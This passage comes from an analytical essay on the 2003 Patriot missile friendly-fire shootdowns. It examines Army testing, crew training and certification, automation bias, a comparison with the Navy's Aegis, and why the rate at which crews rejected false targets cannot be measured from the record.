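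The Army therefore went to war without having measured how often crews rejected false nominations. A proper test might have shown that they caught almost all of them, which would make the two shootdowns look like rare failures of a good safeguard. If it had shown that they caught almost none, the Army would have had a strong reason to change the software, the procedures or the training before the war. Hawley says the war proved the assumption unwarranted. The shootdowns do show that crews could not be trusted to catch every error, but not how often crews would have caught errors in a test.

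Hawley's "never" is a strong claim about two decades of testing, and he does not list the reports he reviewed. He was well placed to make it, since he had worked on Patriot before it entered service and had read classified documents from the inquiries. His criticism also includes his own profession. But he was arguing for more rigorous human-factors work, which gave him some reason to emphasise that it had been missing. The 1996 plan supports his claim only for that one test. The most likely exception is the postponed requirement on erroneous engagements. If the Army later checked it with ordinary crews at the consoles, it tested the crew and computer together at least partially.

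DOT&E described Patriot in 1998 as highly automated "with the capability for human override". A technician can confirm this capability by pressing the right buttons, but finding out whether a crew will use it against a convincing missile symbol requires a test with false nominations.

### Why did known problems persist?

According to Hawley, many of the human-performance problems of 2003 had begun to appear in earlier tests. The most common response was to dismiss them as isolated training issues that Army schools or units could fix later, but mostly nobody did. There were exceptions, such as Ash and colleagues, who mention a 1993 test in which missing training and support plans degraded Patriot's performance and who intended to look at this again in 1996.

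Army rules may explain why training problems were easier to put off than equipment problems. When a test revealed an equipment fault, the programme manager had to produce a "get well" plan before the Army would release the system to units, and an independent evaluator monitored the plan's progress. The evaluator believed it had no authority to require a similar plan from the commands responsible for training. It could tell them about a problem, but they did not have to reply. Hawley observed this during a test in 2006, so it is only indirect evidence about the 1990s, but if the same rules applied then, nobody was obliged to solve a problem once it was called a training issue.

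Hawley says the developers kept looking for technical remedies, such as artificial intelligence and ways of recognising aircraft that do not answer IFF queries. He argues that these efforts left the basic problem unsolved, while information about the faults did not reach training or procedures. The crews who were supposed to compensate for the computer's errors therefore did not know which errors to expect.

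The Defense Science Board said it was "puzzled" that the poor performance of Mode 4 had never led to a proper fix. In a passage from the trade publication Inside Defense, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, former Pentagon test chief Philip Coyle suggested that the Pentagon had not given IFF the importance it gave expensive, highly visible programmes. If so, more exercises might not have helped, because the problem was already well known.

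### Did soldiers get to test the software too late?

Ding gives a more general explanation in *Machine Failing*. He argues that the US military usually develops software in a "waterfall" sequence, in which officials set the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and soldiers try it near the end. By then changing the basic design is expensive, so the military fields the system with known problems and leaves the operators to deal with them.

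Two episodes from Patriot's history support him. Hawley told Ding that one early interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. User tests had revealed the problem, but the Army had already spent the money and fielded it anyway. In the 1991 Gulf War, a timing error in Patriot's software built up during long continuous operation, and a battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Technical specialists already knew about the error and had written a patch, but they did not prioritize it because they assumed crews would not run the computer for so long without restarting it. Closer contact with crews might have corrected that assumption.

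Ding's evidence is weaker for the faults that mattered in 2003. He attributes the poor IFF performance to technology that Raytheon developed, but the Defense Science Board, which he cites, described combat identification as a shortfall that went beyond Patriot. Different Patriot software could not have prevented the probable power failure in the Tornado's IFF.

Ding also cites the General Accounting Office, the congressional auditor, which reported in June 1983 that the Army had decided to go ahead with production even though tests had identified major problems. That was before Patriot entered service and two years before the software contract with which Ding begins his account, though he does present it as an example from an earlier stage of development. But in this case the Army had the test results before it decided on production, so late evidence was not the main problem.

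Patriot's later development was also less of a single sequence than the waterfall model implies. Ash and colleagues write that each previous upgrade had an operational test, or a combined developmental and operational one, before fielding. For Configuration 2, the Army held a separate test of training, tactics and organisation two months before the main test. Each round of testing came late for its own upgrade but early enough to influence the next. If classification faults survived several rounds, the timing of the tests can only partly explain why.

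Ding writes that the Army waited until the end of development to test whether operators could meet the demands on them. Hawley says it never tested whether they could compensate for classification errors. Involving soldiers earlier would have helped a good deal if Ding is right. But if Hawley is right, it would have helped only if the exercises contained false nominations and somebody counted the crews' responses, because soldiers can't give useful feedback about an error they have never seen or noticed.

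Ding also doubts that more experienced operators would have reduced the risk much, because crews had so little time and information. That may be true, but it assumes that even very good crews would usually have missed the computer's mistakes, just as the Army assumed that ordinary crews would catch them. Neither Ding nor the Army had test results to support these guesses about the rejection rate.

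## What did crew training and certification measure?

A Patriot crew had to pass a certification before joining its unit's operational rotation, which gave the Army another chance to find out whether soldiers would refuse a false target. According to Hawley, training before the war focused too much on certifying crews and too little on developing their skills. The Army came to treat successful drills as proof that the training had worked and that the crew was ready for duty.

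### How long did it take to qualify?

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) estimated how long a newcomer needed to qualify for one of the two consoles. The estimates came from conversations with experts a year or two after the war, so they are only a rough guide to 2003.

An officer could qualify as a tactical control officer in about eight months, with four months of Patriot instruction and as little as four months of on-the-job training. An enlisted soldier could qualify as a tactical control assistant in about nine months. The enlisted course lasted 19 weeks, but more than half of it dealt with maintenance, which left less than ten weeks for learning to fight an air battle.

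In Israel, which also uses Patriot, officers needed at least 31 months of courses and unit service before they could serve as tactical control officers during a real alert. Their operator training covered only air battle operations. After certification they had to keep passing hands-on exams, and anyone who failed one was automatically removed from alert duty.

Hawley and his co-authors also looked at American air traffic controllers, whose training took 28 to 40 months. Controllers began with four months at an academy, where each student had about two instructors, one to coach and one to check skills. They then worked as apprentices at their assigned centre, and could direct traffic alone only after they met performance standards and a mentor judged them ready.

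The comparison shows that other organisations demanded much more preparation before they trusted someone with similar decisions, though Hawley and colleagues do not claim that either organisation had found the right length of training. Months of experience are also hard to compare between these jobs, because a controller handles real aircraft on every shift, while a Patriot operator may serve for years without a real engagement. The comparison includes no rejection rates, so it cannot show that Israeli crews were better at refusing false nominations.

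The report also cites research that puts the minimum for entry-level expertise in a complex activity at 5,000 hours of practice. A trainee who spent eight months of 40-hour weeks doing nothing but practising would get about 1,400 hours. The 5,000-hour figure is a rough rule, and other researchers the report cites put the number at 10,000.

### What did a crew have to do to pass?

The Army board of inquiry into the shootdowns criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over "the exercise of high-level judgment". It called the system "too lethal" to entrust to crews "trained to such a limited standard". The board's report is classified, and the public knows these remarks through Hawley's quotations, so outsiders cannot check their context or see what evidence the board had about individual crews. The published British summary also found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly,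 engage early and trust the system, which supports part of the criticism. But the two countries shared evidence, so their agreement is not fully independent.

Hawley explains the criticism by comparing air battle training with training for "march order and emplacement", the routine for packing up a battery and setting it up at a new site. Drills suit this routine because the steps have a fixed order, an evaluator can time them and count mistakes, and crews get faster with repetition.

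An operator deciding whether a missile symbol is really an aircraft has no fixed order of steps to follow. He might start with the track's speed, its route, what he knows about friendly flights, or a call to another unit, and any of these could lead to the right answer. The 2006 report warns that a trainee could meet every individual task standard and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle as a whole.

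The researcher Jens Rasmussen's division of operators' work into three kinds of behaviour helps to explain this. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) use it in *The Human Side of Automation*, a general introduction to how people supervise automated systems. Skill-based behaviour is practised action that needs little conscious thought, such as typing a command. Rule-based behaviour is applying a known rule to a familiar situation. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning about what is happening when no rule fits.

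Drills mainly build skill-based and rule-based behaviour. In the Tornado case, the rule favoured firing because the symbol indicated a missile heading for the battery and there was no reply to the IFF query. An operator had to reason about why the rule might be wrong this time to refuse to fire.

A drill can fail to test this ability. Suppose a certification exercise presents 20 targets, all real missiles. One crew checks each target against everything else it knows before approving it, while another approves whatever the computer nominates. Both score 20 out of 20, and the second crew is faster. If the examiner replaces one missile with a friendly aircraft mislabelled as a missile and sets the pass mark at 90 per cent, the second crew shoots down the aircraft and still passes with 19 out of 20.

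The Army's evaluations before 2003 probably did not include even that one aircraft. Hawley writes that individual and unit evaluations tested only whether crews performed routine drills satisfactorily. Training also left out Patriot's known classification faults, and Hawley adds that users could still believe the computer would not confuse aircraft with missiles. A crew could therefore pass without ever rejecting a false nomination.

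This is an inference, because Hawley's 2007 report does not reproduce a certification standard or an exercise script. Some commanders may have set their crews harder problems than the standard required, but the Army could not have identified those crews from their certification.

Routine unit training did not necessarily fill the gap. Hawley and colleagues describe much of the training they observed in units after the war as "free play", in which crews worked through simulated battles without close supervision or expert feedback. Crews also began to recognise a scenario after about three runs and to act on what they knew was coming. A crew that shot down a simulated friendly aircraft in such a session might never learn what evidence it had missed.

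Klein and Pierce, researchers cited by Hawley, call the result "experiosclerosis". Crews believe they are ready for combat because they are good at the routines, but the routines restrict them when something unusual happens. On this account, certification could make matters worse by giving crews and commanders confidence in an ability that nobody had tested.

### What did the Patriot Vigilance project conclude?

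Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, raised the problem with the Army Research Laboratory in 2004. In an e-mail that Hawley quotes, he asked how to establish vigilance at the right moment in a job of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He thought Patriot operators had shown a "lack of vigilance", had not taken in what was on their screens and had placed "absolute trust in automation".

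The laboratory's study became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. Its staff spent most of that summer and autumn reading documents from the inquiries, interviewing knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss and watching Patriot training and operations. They briefed Vane in October. According to Hawley, Vane wanted to understand how the air defence branch had reached a position in which the two shootdowns were "almost inevitable". He had not asked for another reconstruction of the events.

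The project's answer was a causal model that begins with "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate functions, and users adopt them, without enough thought about the effect on human performance. Operators are left with whatever the machine cannot handle, which in Patriot's case included catching the computer's mistakes. Developers and testers paid little attention to what this leftover work was, whether people could do it, how to train them for it, or how it affected the reliability of the crew and computer together.

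The 2005 report explains why the work left to operators can be so difficult. Even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when little is happening on it. They may also lose the understanding of the situation that they need when they suddenly have to step in. Designers sometimes try to keep operators attentive by having them fill in a log, but operators can do this without thinking about what the entries mean.

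In the model, two further conditions made the problem worse. The Army did not fully acknowledge the computer's faults in classifying tracks, and there was a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". Together with Patriot's apparent success in 1991, these conditions encouraged a culture of unquestioning trust. Drill-based training reinforced that trust, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the posts where someone needed to challenge the computer.

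The model ends with automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. In Hawley's account, this bias made crews monitor the system less carefully and accept its recommendations with little thought.

Hawley warns against blaming the crews too much. He traces their behaviour to decisions that developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The shift to supervising the computer had also been gradual, so there was no obvious moment at which the Army had to redesign the training.

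### Why did crews trust the computer so much?

Hawley thinks the trust grew out of the 1991 Gulf War. In his 2017 account, the Army came home "very full of itself" about Patriot and became complacent. There had been anecdotal reports of close calls, in which classification or identification problems in automatic mode endangered friendly aircraft, but Patriot had not shot one down. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley gives no figures for either change.

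*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. According to the guidance, operators had very little time to decide once the system had classified a target as a ballistic missile. An operator who trusted the computer in 2003 was therefore following the Army's stated preference as well as his own habits.

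Inexperienced operators probably found this trust harder to question. The Army tended to put inexperienced people in the battery's engagement control station and the battalion's control room, the two places where someone could most directly stop a mistaken engagement. An operator who has spent many hours watching friendly traffic knows better what a jet returning to base looks like on the screen. But Hawley's 2007 report does not give the length of service of the soldiers involved in either shootdown, so we cannot tell how much inexperience contributed to those two decisions.

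Training had also narrowed. According to the Army's 2003 lessons-learned briefing, which Government Executive obtained, tactical control officers had trained for 12 years mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". Over the same period, the Pentagon had spent $3 billion on improving Patriot's ability to track and destroy ballistic missiles. The magazine reports no test scores to support the word "atrophied", so it may have been an expert judgement rather than a measured decline.

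Missile training and aircraft training encourage different habits. Against a real ballistic missile, a crew usually does best to trust the computer and act quickly. To follow aircraft, operators must remember where friendly flights are, notice how they move and judge whether a new track makes sense among them. When the computer labelled an aircraft as a missile, the crew was likely to respond as it had been trained to respond to missiles.

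Even a crew with better aircraft skills would have needed information, and the isolated battery that shot down the Tornado had very little. In the F/A-18 case, a skilled operator would have had more opportunity to ask other units about friendly aircraft.

### Was it automation bias?

Vane's description of the problem as one of vigilance only partly fits the shootdowns. Kahn and colleagues treat them as errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice, rather than errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the symbol, checked for an IFF reply and fired, and a more alert crew with the same beliefs might have done the same thing sooner.

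Kahn and her co-authors also write that in some of the incidents, which they do not identify, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. If the Tornado shootdown was one of them, this supports the view that the Patriot crew authorised the shot, and it means that human confirmation was required but did not prevent the error.

It is harder to show that the crews' trust was a bias. The clearest sign of automation bias is trusting the machine despite good contrary evidence, or failing to look for evidence that is available. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little evidence against the missile symbol, and in the F/A-18 case three control posts appeared to agree. A careful person who believed that Patriot almost never confused aircraft with missiles might reasonably have fired in both situations.

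In that case, the crews' main mistake was a false belief about the computer that they had learned from the Army. Hawley says the operators did what they had been trained to do, which is consistent with this reading. He still calls their error automation bias, and it fits his definition because the crews relied on the computer more than they should have. But the term can make the problem sound like a quirk of human psychology, when much of it may have been missing information.

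Research cited in the 2006 report found that people can manage imperfect automation if they know beforehand how and why it fails. If the crews simply lacked this knowledge, the Army could have improved their decisions by telling them about the known faults and letting them practise with examples. This training would have helped less if people tend to defer to a computer even after such warnings. Hawley and colleagues were unsure whether even well-prepared operators could reliably tell when to trust the system.

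The Patriot Vigilance project could not establish how much training contributed to the shootdowns, because it was a retrospective case study of two failures. It did not compare experienced crews with inexperienced ones, or crews trained on drills with crews trained on ambiguous situations. Other American batteries had crews from the same training system and shot down no friendly aircraft. Training may have raised the risk everywhere, but some other factor must help explain why the shootdowns happened at these batteries. The Tornado battery's isolation and the confusion over launcher status in the F/A-18 case are obvious candidates.

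Studying only shootdowns also leaves out any crews who refused a false nomination. If many crews did so in 2003, the training was not as poor as the model suggests.

The investigators also had views about the shootdowns before they began. Vane's request was based on the assumption that the shootdowns had been close to inevitable. Hawley had written the first version of *The Human Side of Automation* in 1992, when he was trying to persuade the Army to be cautious about automatic mode. He recalls that a senior warrant officer from the Army's investigation later told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

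This early warning counts in his favour because he cannot have made it with hindsight. But he had also expected a failure of this kind for over a decade and knew which causes he would look for. The Defense Science Board's conclusions, delivered a month after his briefing to Vane, offer some outside support. The panel recommended training crews on confusing scenarios that included events they had not been briefed on. However, it was reviewing the same war and the same shootdowns, so its agreement is not a substitute for comparing crews.

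The model as a whole is a convincing account of how the Army came to have crews who were unlikely to question the computer. It cannot show how much each cause contributed, or how much the rejection rate would have risen with better training.

### Did the Navy avoid the problem with Aegis?

The nearest thing to a comparison is a study by Kahn and colleagues of how the Army uses Patriot and how the Navy uses Aegis, a ship-based air-defence system. Both systems track aircraft and missiles, can guide interceptors to them, and offer a confirm mode and a veto mode. Because the technology is so similar, the researchers attribute the differences in use to the two organisations.

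It argues that the Army favoured the computer's decisions, while the Navy favoured those of its sailors. In an Aegis air engagement, several qualified people work on identifying a track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Patriot crews in 2003 could have used the advice in a 1991 Navy training manual, which warned that IFF equipment might not be working properly and recommended getting as many air units as possible to look at a contact that did not reply.

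However, if there is no correct IFF reply and no time to investigate, the manual says "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that applied this rule to the Tornado would probably have fired as well.

In 1988 the Navy's USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and her co-authors, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The crew misread or disregarded correct information from the computer, which is roughly the opposite of what happened with Patriot.

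The study concludes that people can misinterpret a system even when they have been taught to be sceptical of it. This conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because the manual the study quotes was published three years after the shootdown and cannot show how the Vincennes crew had trained. The Navy changed its views on training partly because of the shootdown. Hawley and colleagues write that more than ten years of research led the Navy to conclude that Aegis operators needed to practise making decisions in ambiguous situations and working as teams. The Navy's training in 2003 may therefore be a better example for the Army than its training in 1988.

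Differences in mission and crew weaken the comparison further. A Patriot crew facing ballistic missiles had only two people at the consoles and very little time for discussion, while the Navy could assign identification to a larger team. The Navy's preference for human decisions may partly reflect the time and people it had, rather than a different attitude to automation. Extra people do not always prevent errors, though. In the F/A-18 case, the staff of three Patriot control posts reinforced each other's mistake.

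The study gives no count of false nominations or refusals for either system, so it cannot show that Aegis crews were better at rejecting false nominations. Its section on Patriot training repeats quotations about "rote drills" and unquestioning trust that Hawley published in 2007, so it is doubtful as an independent second source for the criticism. The comparison does show that a system of this type could be run without relying heavily on the computer. It remains unknown whether a Patriot crew with Navy-style training would have refused more false targets in the time it had.

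## Does the combat record show a gap, and how large was it?

From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board studied Patriot's performance in Iraq, and in January 2005 it published a short summary of its classified report. It called the missile defence a "substantial success" but identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. First, Mode 4, the encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft, had performed very poorly. Second, Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the AWACS radar planes lacked the data links and track matching needed for a common picture of the sky. Third, Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The panel thought this would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq a handful of enemy missiles flew among tens of thousands of friendly sorties.

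Based on these findings, the panel recommended that the Pentagon repair Mode 4, set up safe return corridors for aircraft and improve the shared air picture. It also wanted operators to have more oversight and control of Patriot's major actions, which would mean changing the software, displays and training. It expected later wars to be harder because Patriot might have to fight missiles and aircraft at the same time. In 2003 Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, apart from defending itself against anti-radiation missiles.

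The panel did not write in its summary that tests had overstated crews' ability to catch the computer's errors. It mentioned exercises only in connection with IFF, and complained that nobody had acted on the correct warning they gave. The conclusion that crews did worse in combat than tests had suggested depends on combining the panel's findings with Hawley's claim that the Army assumed crews would compensate for classification errors and never checked. Both may be right, but together they do not provide the figures from before and during the war needed to measure a drop in performance.

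Hawley quotes two unclassified passages from the full report that go slightly further than the summary. In one, the panel recommended a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy for Patriot, with operators aware of and in control of the engagement process. In the other, it asked for training on confusing and complex scenarios "that contain unbriefed surprises". Since the panel felt the need to ask for surprises, crews had probably practised mostly on what they expected to see. The passage contains no information about how crews had scored in any test.

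An Army document written a year before Hawley briefed General Vane supports the criticism of training. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper, listed training and equipment-compatibility problems that "may have been a contributing factor" in the friendly fire. It said that Patriot units concentrated on Table VIII, a crew qualification exercise, which limited "their ability to execute assigned missions", and that few people knew much about the settings that staff load into Patriot beforehand or how these affect the air battle. Hawley is therefore not the only source for the complaint about certification, but the paper's version is a one-line judgement by Army staff, with no scores to support it.

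### Two shootdowns out of how many?

Hawley's fratricide rate of 18 per cent comes from only eleven engagements, two of which were fratricides, so the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 52 per cent. Even this range may be too narrow, because the calculation treats the engagements as independent, although the crews came from the same training system. Also, after the Tornado was lost, commanders introduced the standby arrangement that, in Hawley's account, contributed to the loss of the F/A-18.

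The number of engagements is also uncertain. In *Machine Failing*, Ding gives a rate of 25 per cent, or three engagements out of twelve, and CBS News' *60 Minutes* report *The Patriot Flawed?* uses the same count. Both include the F-16 that fired at a Patriot radar after the radar had locked on to it, but neither says the battery launched a missile. The figure therefore combines two shootdowns by Patriot with an attack on a Patriot radar. The panel counted nine successful intercepts, but Central Command had earlier claimed at least ten, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. Ten intercepts and two shootdowns would make the rate two in twelve, or 17 per cent.

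Patriot may also have fired at nothing the day before the Tornado was lost. A Military.com article, *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), quotes Robert Riggs, the Dallas television reporter, on a log of the air battle. The log records that about twelve hours before the Tornado shootdown, a battery "auto engaged a spurious track" and the missile "fired before they could override". If the entry is accurate and the battery was American, US units made three wrong engagements out of twelve, or 25 per cent. Ding's figure is also 25 per cent, but for a different reason. Hawley's count of nine missiles and two aircraft does not include this launch. Only one reporter's quotation from the log is public, and it does not identify the battery, so the third wrong engagement is possible but not established.

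A shot at a false track can easily be left out of the record, or even recorded as a success. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a review of the 1991 Gulf War, describes Patriot engagements of false targets on 18 January 1991. One battery was credited with the first successful Scud intercept, and the mistake went unrecognised in most reports until after the war. The evidence for the nine successes of 2003 is stronger. The Defense Science Board wrote that enough other sensors had observed eight of them to call them successes, and it judged the ninth a probable success.

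The shootdowns look much rarer when measured against all coalition flights. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, with a 95 per cent interval from about one in 5,700 to one in 170,000. This rate understates the danger to a pilot who flew near a battery, because many sorties never came within Patriot's range. The sortie count also covers 30 days of fighting, while Patriot fired only in the first two weeks. If the sorties were spread evenly over the month, the rate for those two weeks was about one in 9,600.

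The panel used a still larger denominator. It wrote that the possible observations of friendly aircraft were in the millions, and argued that with so much traffic even a very rare error becomes likely. It counted up to 40 American batteries and 22 from other countries, although the U.S. Army counted only 13 allied batteries. The panel's estimate probably came from multiplying 60 batteries by 41,000 sorties, which gives about 2.5 million. The true number was lower, because no battery could have observed every flight.

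None of these figures is a rejection rate. The 18 per cent depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had intercepted 90 Iraqi missiles and still shot down the same two aircraft, the figure would have been about 2 per cent. If Iraq had fired none, it would have been 100 per cent. The crews could have been equally good at recognising false targets in all three cases. Similarly, the figure per sortie falls whenever more aircraft fly, even if they fly nowhere near a battery.

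### The missing denominator

If the computer made *N* false nominations and crews accepted *a* of them, the rejection rate is 1 − *a*/*N*. The public record suggests that *a* was two, or perhaps three, but gives no value for *N*. The table shows what difference *N* makes if crews accepted two false nominations and the computer also nominated nine real missiles, once each.

| False nominations | Refused by crews | Rejection rate | Share of all nominations that were real missiles |
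|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 82% |
| 20 | 18 | 90% | 31% |
| 200 | 198 | 99% | 4% |

Two aircraft were lost, but the number of false nominations, *N*, is uncertain. If there were only two, the crews provided no protection. If there were 200, they stopped nearly every error of a very unreliable computer, and the Army would have gained more by repairing the software than by criticising the operators. A third wrong engagement would lower the share of errors stopped from 90 to 85 per cent if *N* were 20, and from 99 to 98.5 per cent if it were 200. These changes matter far less than the uncertainty about *N*.

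The last column helps to show whether the crews' trust in the computer was reasonable. If the computer made two false nominations in the whole war, a missile symbol was right about four times out of five, and a crew with no other information had good reason to believe it. If it made 200, the symbol was wrong more than nine times out of ten, and a crew that knew this and fired on the symbol alone would clearly show automation bias. We can't easily judge how irrational the operators were without knowing how many false nominations they had seen.

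The Defense Science Board found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was assigned to defend, which suggests that crews did not reject any real missiles. However, the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* describes a report by the Army's regional air-defence command. According to that report, Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, and Patriot did not engage 14 of them. Four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. The command implied that at least three others were not heading for anything important, but it gave no official explanation for the rest. Some may have been cruise missiles, which radar has difficulty tracking. This account does not indicate that a crew saw a real missile and chose not to engage it, but it does not rule that out.

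### How many false nominations did crews see and refuse?

The best public evidence comes from Riggs, who was embedded with an American Patriot battalion, the 5th Battalion of the 52nd Air Defense Artillery. He reported "hundreds" of false missile tracks. He saw some of them on the screens in Kuwait before the invasion, and he watched an officer write daily reports on the problem for higher command. Soldiers told him they had never seen anything like it before operating in Kuwait.

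Army documents support his general description, though not his number. CBS News quotes an Army report as saying that "various Patriot locations throughout the theater" were identifying "spurious TBMs", meaning ballistic missiles that did not exist. The U.S. Army information paper adds that Patriot sites in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not share information about such anomalies with each other. Both articles that use the word "hundreds" attribute it to Riggs, so the second does not confirm the first.

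The hundreds of false tracks may have led to fewer false nominations. According to CBS News, the Patriot computers usually corrected these mistakes on their own. If a track disappears before the system presents it as a target, the crew has no nomination to refuse. A reporter adding up incidents could also have counted the same false track more than once if it appeared on the screens of several batteries.

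Riggs describes two occasions on which crews held their fire. The first was the night Nathan White was killed. The other F/A-18 in his flight suddenly changed from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile on Alpha Battery's screen. Alpha was about 100 miles behind the battery that had fired at White, so it had more time. Despite orders to launch, its officers waited and examined the flight data, and the other pilot survived.

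The other occasion was the next day, at Echo Battery, which had fired at White. Its radar showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its battalion and, according to Riggs, had the authority to fire, but its commanders no longer trusted the system enough to do so. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

Alpha's officers seem to have looked at the evidence and reached the right conclusion. Echo's commanders seem to have stopped believing the computer altogether, which would have protected friendly aircraft but might also have led them to ignore a real attack. Riggs's account of Echo conflicts with Hawley's later one, in which the Air Force withdrew Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence, after White's death. The order may not have taken effect by the next day. If it had, Echo's crew was not free to fire, and we can infer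 little about its judgement from its restraint.

Riggs did not witness either event and relied on unnamed sources. His article is also inconsistent about the Tornado, saying in one place that it appeared on the radar as a cruise missile and in another that it appeared as a ballistic missile. The official inquiries found that the computer had labelled it an anti-radiation missile. His reports of widespread false tracks are more credible than his reports of particular refusals, because he saw some of the tracks himself and Army documents also mention them.

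Even if all of these accounts are accurate, we cannot calculate a usable rejection rate from them. There were 17 refusals if we count each of Echo's fifteen tracks separately and include the refusal at Alpha and the near miss before the invasion, when a Raytheon contractor shouted at soldiers not to shoot. With three acceptances, including the spurious track in the log, the rejection rate would be 85 per cent. If Echo's tracks count as one decision, there were only three refusals, and the rate would be 50 per cent. Neither is a fair estimate for the war, because journalists hear about dramatic incidents and rarely about a false target that an operator dismissed in a few seconds.

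Pilots saw some of the same problems from the air. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth as saying that "more than a few" aircrews had to manoeuvre hard, release chaff to confuse the radar and call the AWACS planes to get a Patriot battery to break its radar lock on them. Some of these incidents may have been false nominations that someone outside the battery stopped. But a radar can lock on to an aircraft without the computer presenting it as a target, so a count of locks would not give the missing number either.

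*N* may now be impossible to establish, even with access to the classified reports. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working when White was shot down, and soldiers had complained that the recorders often broke down and that spares were scarce. The Defense Science Board also wrote that investigators often had too little data to determine the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents. If the Army kept the daily reports and battle logs, they could still provide a partial count for some batteries.

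### Which claims of a gap does the evidence support?

The record does not support the claim that crews rejected false targets well in tests and badly in combat. No public test result from before the war includes a rejection rate, and little is known about the rate during the war, as the table shows.

The known results of earlier tests and exercises suggest that they had given a fairly accurate warning of friendly fire. Philip Coyle, who oversaw Pentagon testing from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that soldiers had operated Patriot while pilots flew real aircraft, and that the soldiers would have shot down friendly planes if the missiles had been real. A 1996 Pentagon report mentioned "very high 'fratricide' levels" in the early 1990s. The military also confirmed that Patriot had friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one case, a battery using simulated missiles would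 have destroyed a formation of four F-16s if the missiles had been real.

Hawley claims that the Army never verified its assumption about crews, and these results suggest that it also had evidence against that assumption. Coyle's tests had soldiers at the controls, so the results reflected the crew and the computer together. If friendly aircraft would still have been shot down, the crews were not catching all of the computer's errors. CBS News does not report how many errors the crews did catch, or whether Patriot was in automatic mode, so the rejection rate is still unknown.

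The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's errors, but in at least two engagements they did not. This gap does not show that operators performed worse in combat than they had in exercises.

According to both the Army's information paper and Hawley's report, crews could qualify without learning everything their mission required. The evidence does not show how much worse certified crews were than the Army believed, because the Army had no measurement of their ability to refuse false targets to compare with their performance in Iraq.

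Conditions in Iraq also differed from those in training. John Pike, director of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, told MIT Technology Review that the Army used Patriot in combat in ways it had not trained for in peacetime, and that it had failed to anticipate how nearby batteries could create conflicting tracks. The Arms Control Association reports that the Army command thought electronic interference could have contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. According to Riggs, a Raytheon trainer in Kuwait tried to make the system reproduce the false tracks so that crews could practise with them, but failed. Crews might have been good at spotting the kinds of error they had met in training but still missed unfamiliar ones. This is a plausible explanation for part of the problem, but nobody has published separate results for familiar and unfamiliar errors.

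The record is clearer evidence of a gap in the Army's knowledge and assumptions than of a decline in the crews' performance. It doesn't support a claim such as "tests overstated crews' ability by 30 percentage points". Calculating such a figure would require both the test result and the number of false nominations in combat.

### Would better crews have prevented the losses?

In *Machine Failing*, Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have had the time or information to override the computer. He puts more emphasis on how the system was developed. If soldiers had been involved earlier, he writes, designers might have learned that the classification rules needed to be adaptable to the missiles in a particular region. He calls relying on operators to adapt an "end-of-pipe" solution.

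The log of the spurious engagement fits his view. If the system fired before the crew could override it, greater skill in judging tracks would not have helped unless the crew could also have acted faster. Requiring approval before launch would have given the crew more time. But the quoted words do not show whether the crew recognised the track as false before the system fired or only afterwards.

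Ding's point about time is less convincing for the Tornado, because he quotes the British figure of about one minute. An expert who knew how loose the classification rules were might have used that minute to wait. If Hawley's figure of ten seconds is right, even an expert could have done very little. In either case, the isolated crew had little information.

Ding's argument is weaker for the F/A-18. According to Riggs, an operator could press a tab on the display to see whether a target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The missiles were leaving their launchers before anyone checked this. Alpha Battery's officers examined the flight data for the second jet and held their fire. White might have survived if the officer in the battalion control room had asked for the same check before ordering the launchers to be made ready.

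Alpha was further away and had more time, so its success does not prove that its officers were more skilled. The speed check would have worked only if the track had followed the jet itself. If interference had produced a false track with the path of a ballistic missile, the display might have shown a missile's speed and made the operators more confident in the error.

Echo's crew had dealt with false tracks for weeks, but that experience was not enough to protect them from this one. Their brigade commander had praised the battery as highly motivated and among the units everyone wanted. Riggs's sources say this track looked highly credible and did not resemble any of the earlier false ones. It had a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point on the battery. Even an experienced crew might have believed it, particularly when other Patriot units were reporting the same missile.

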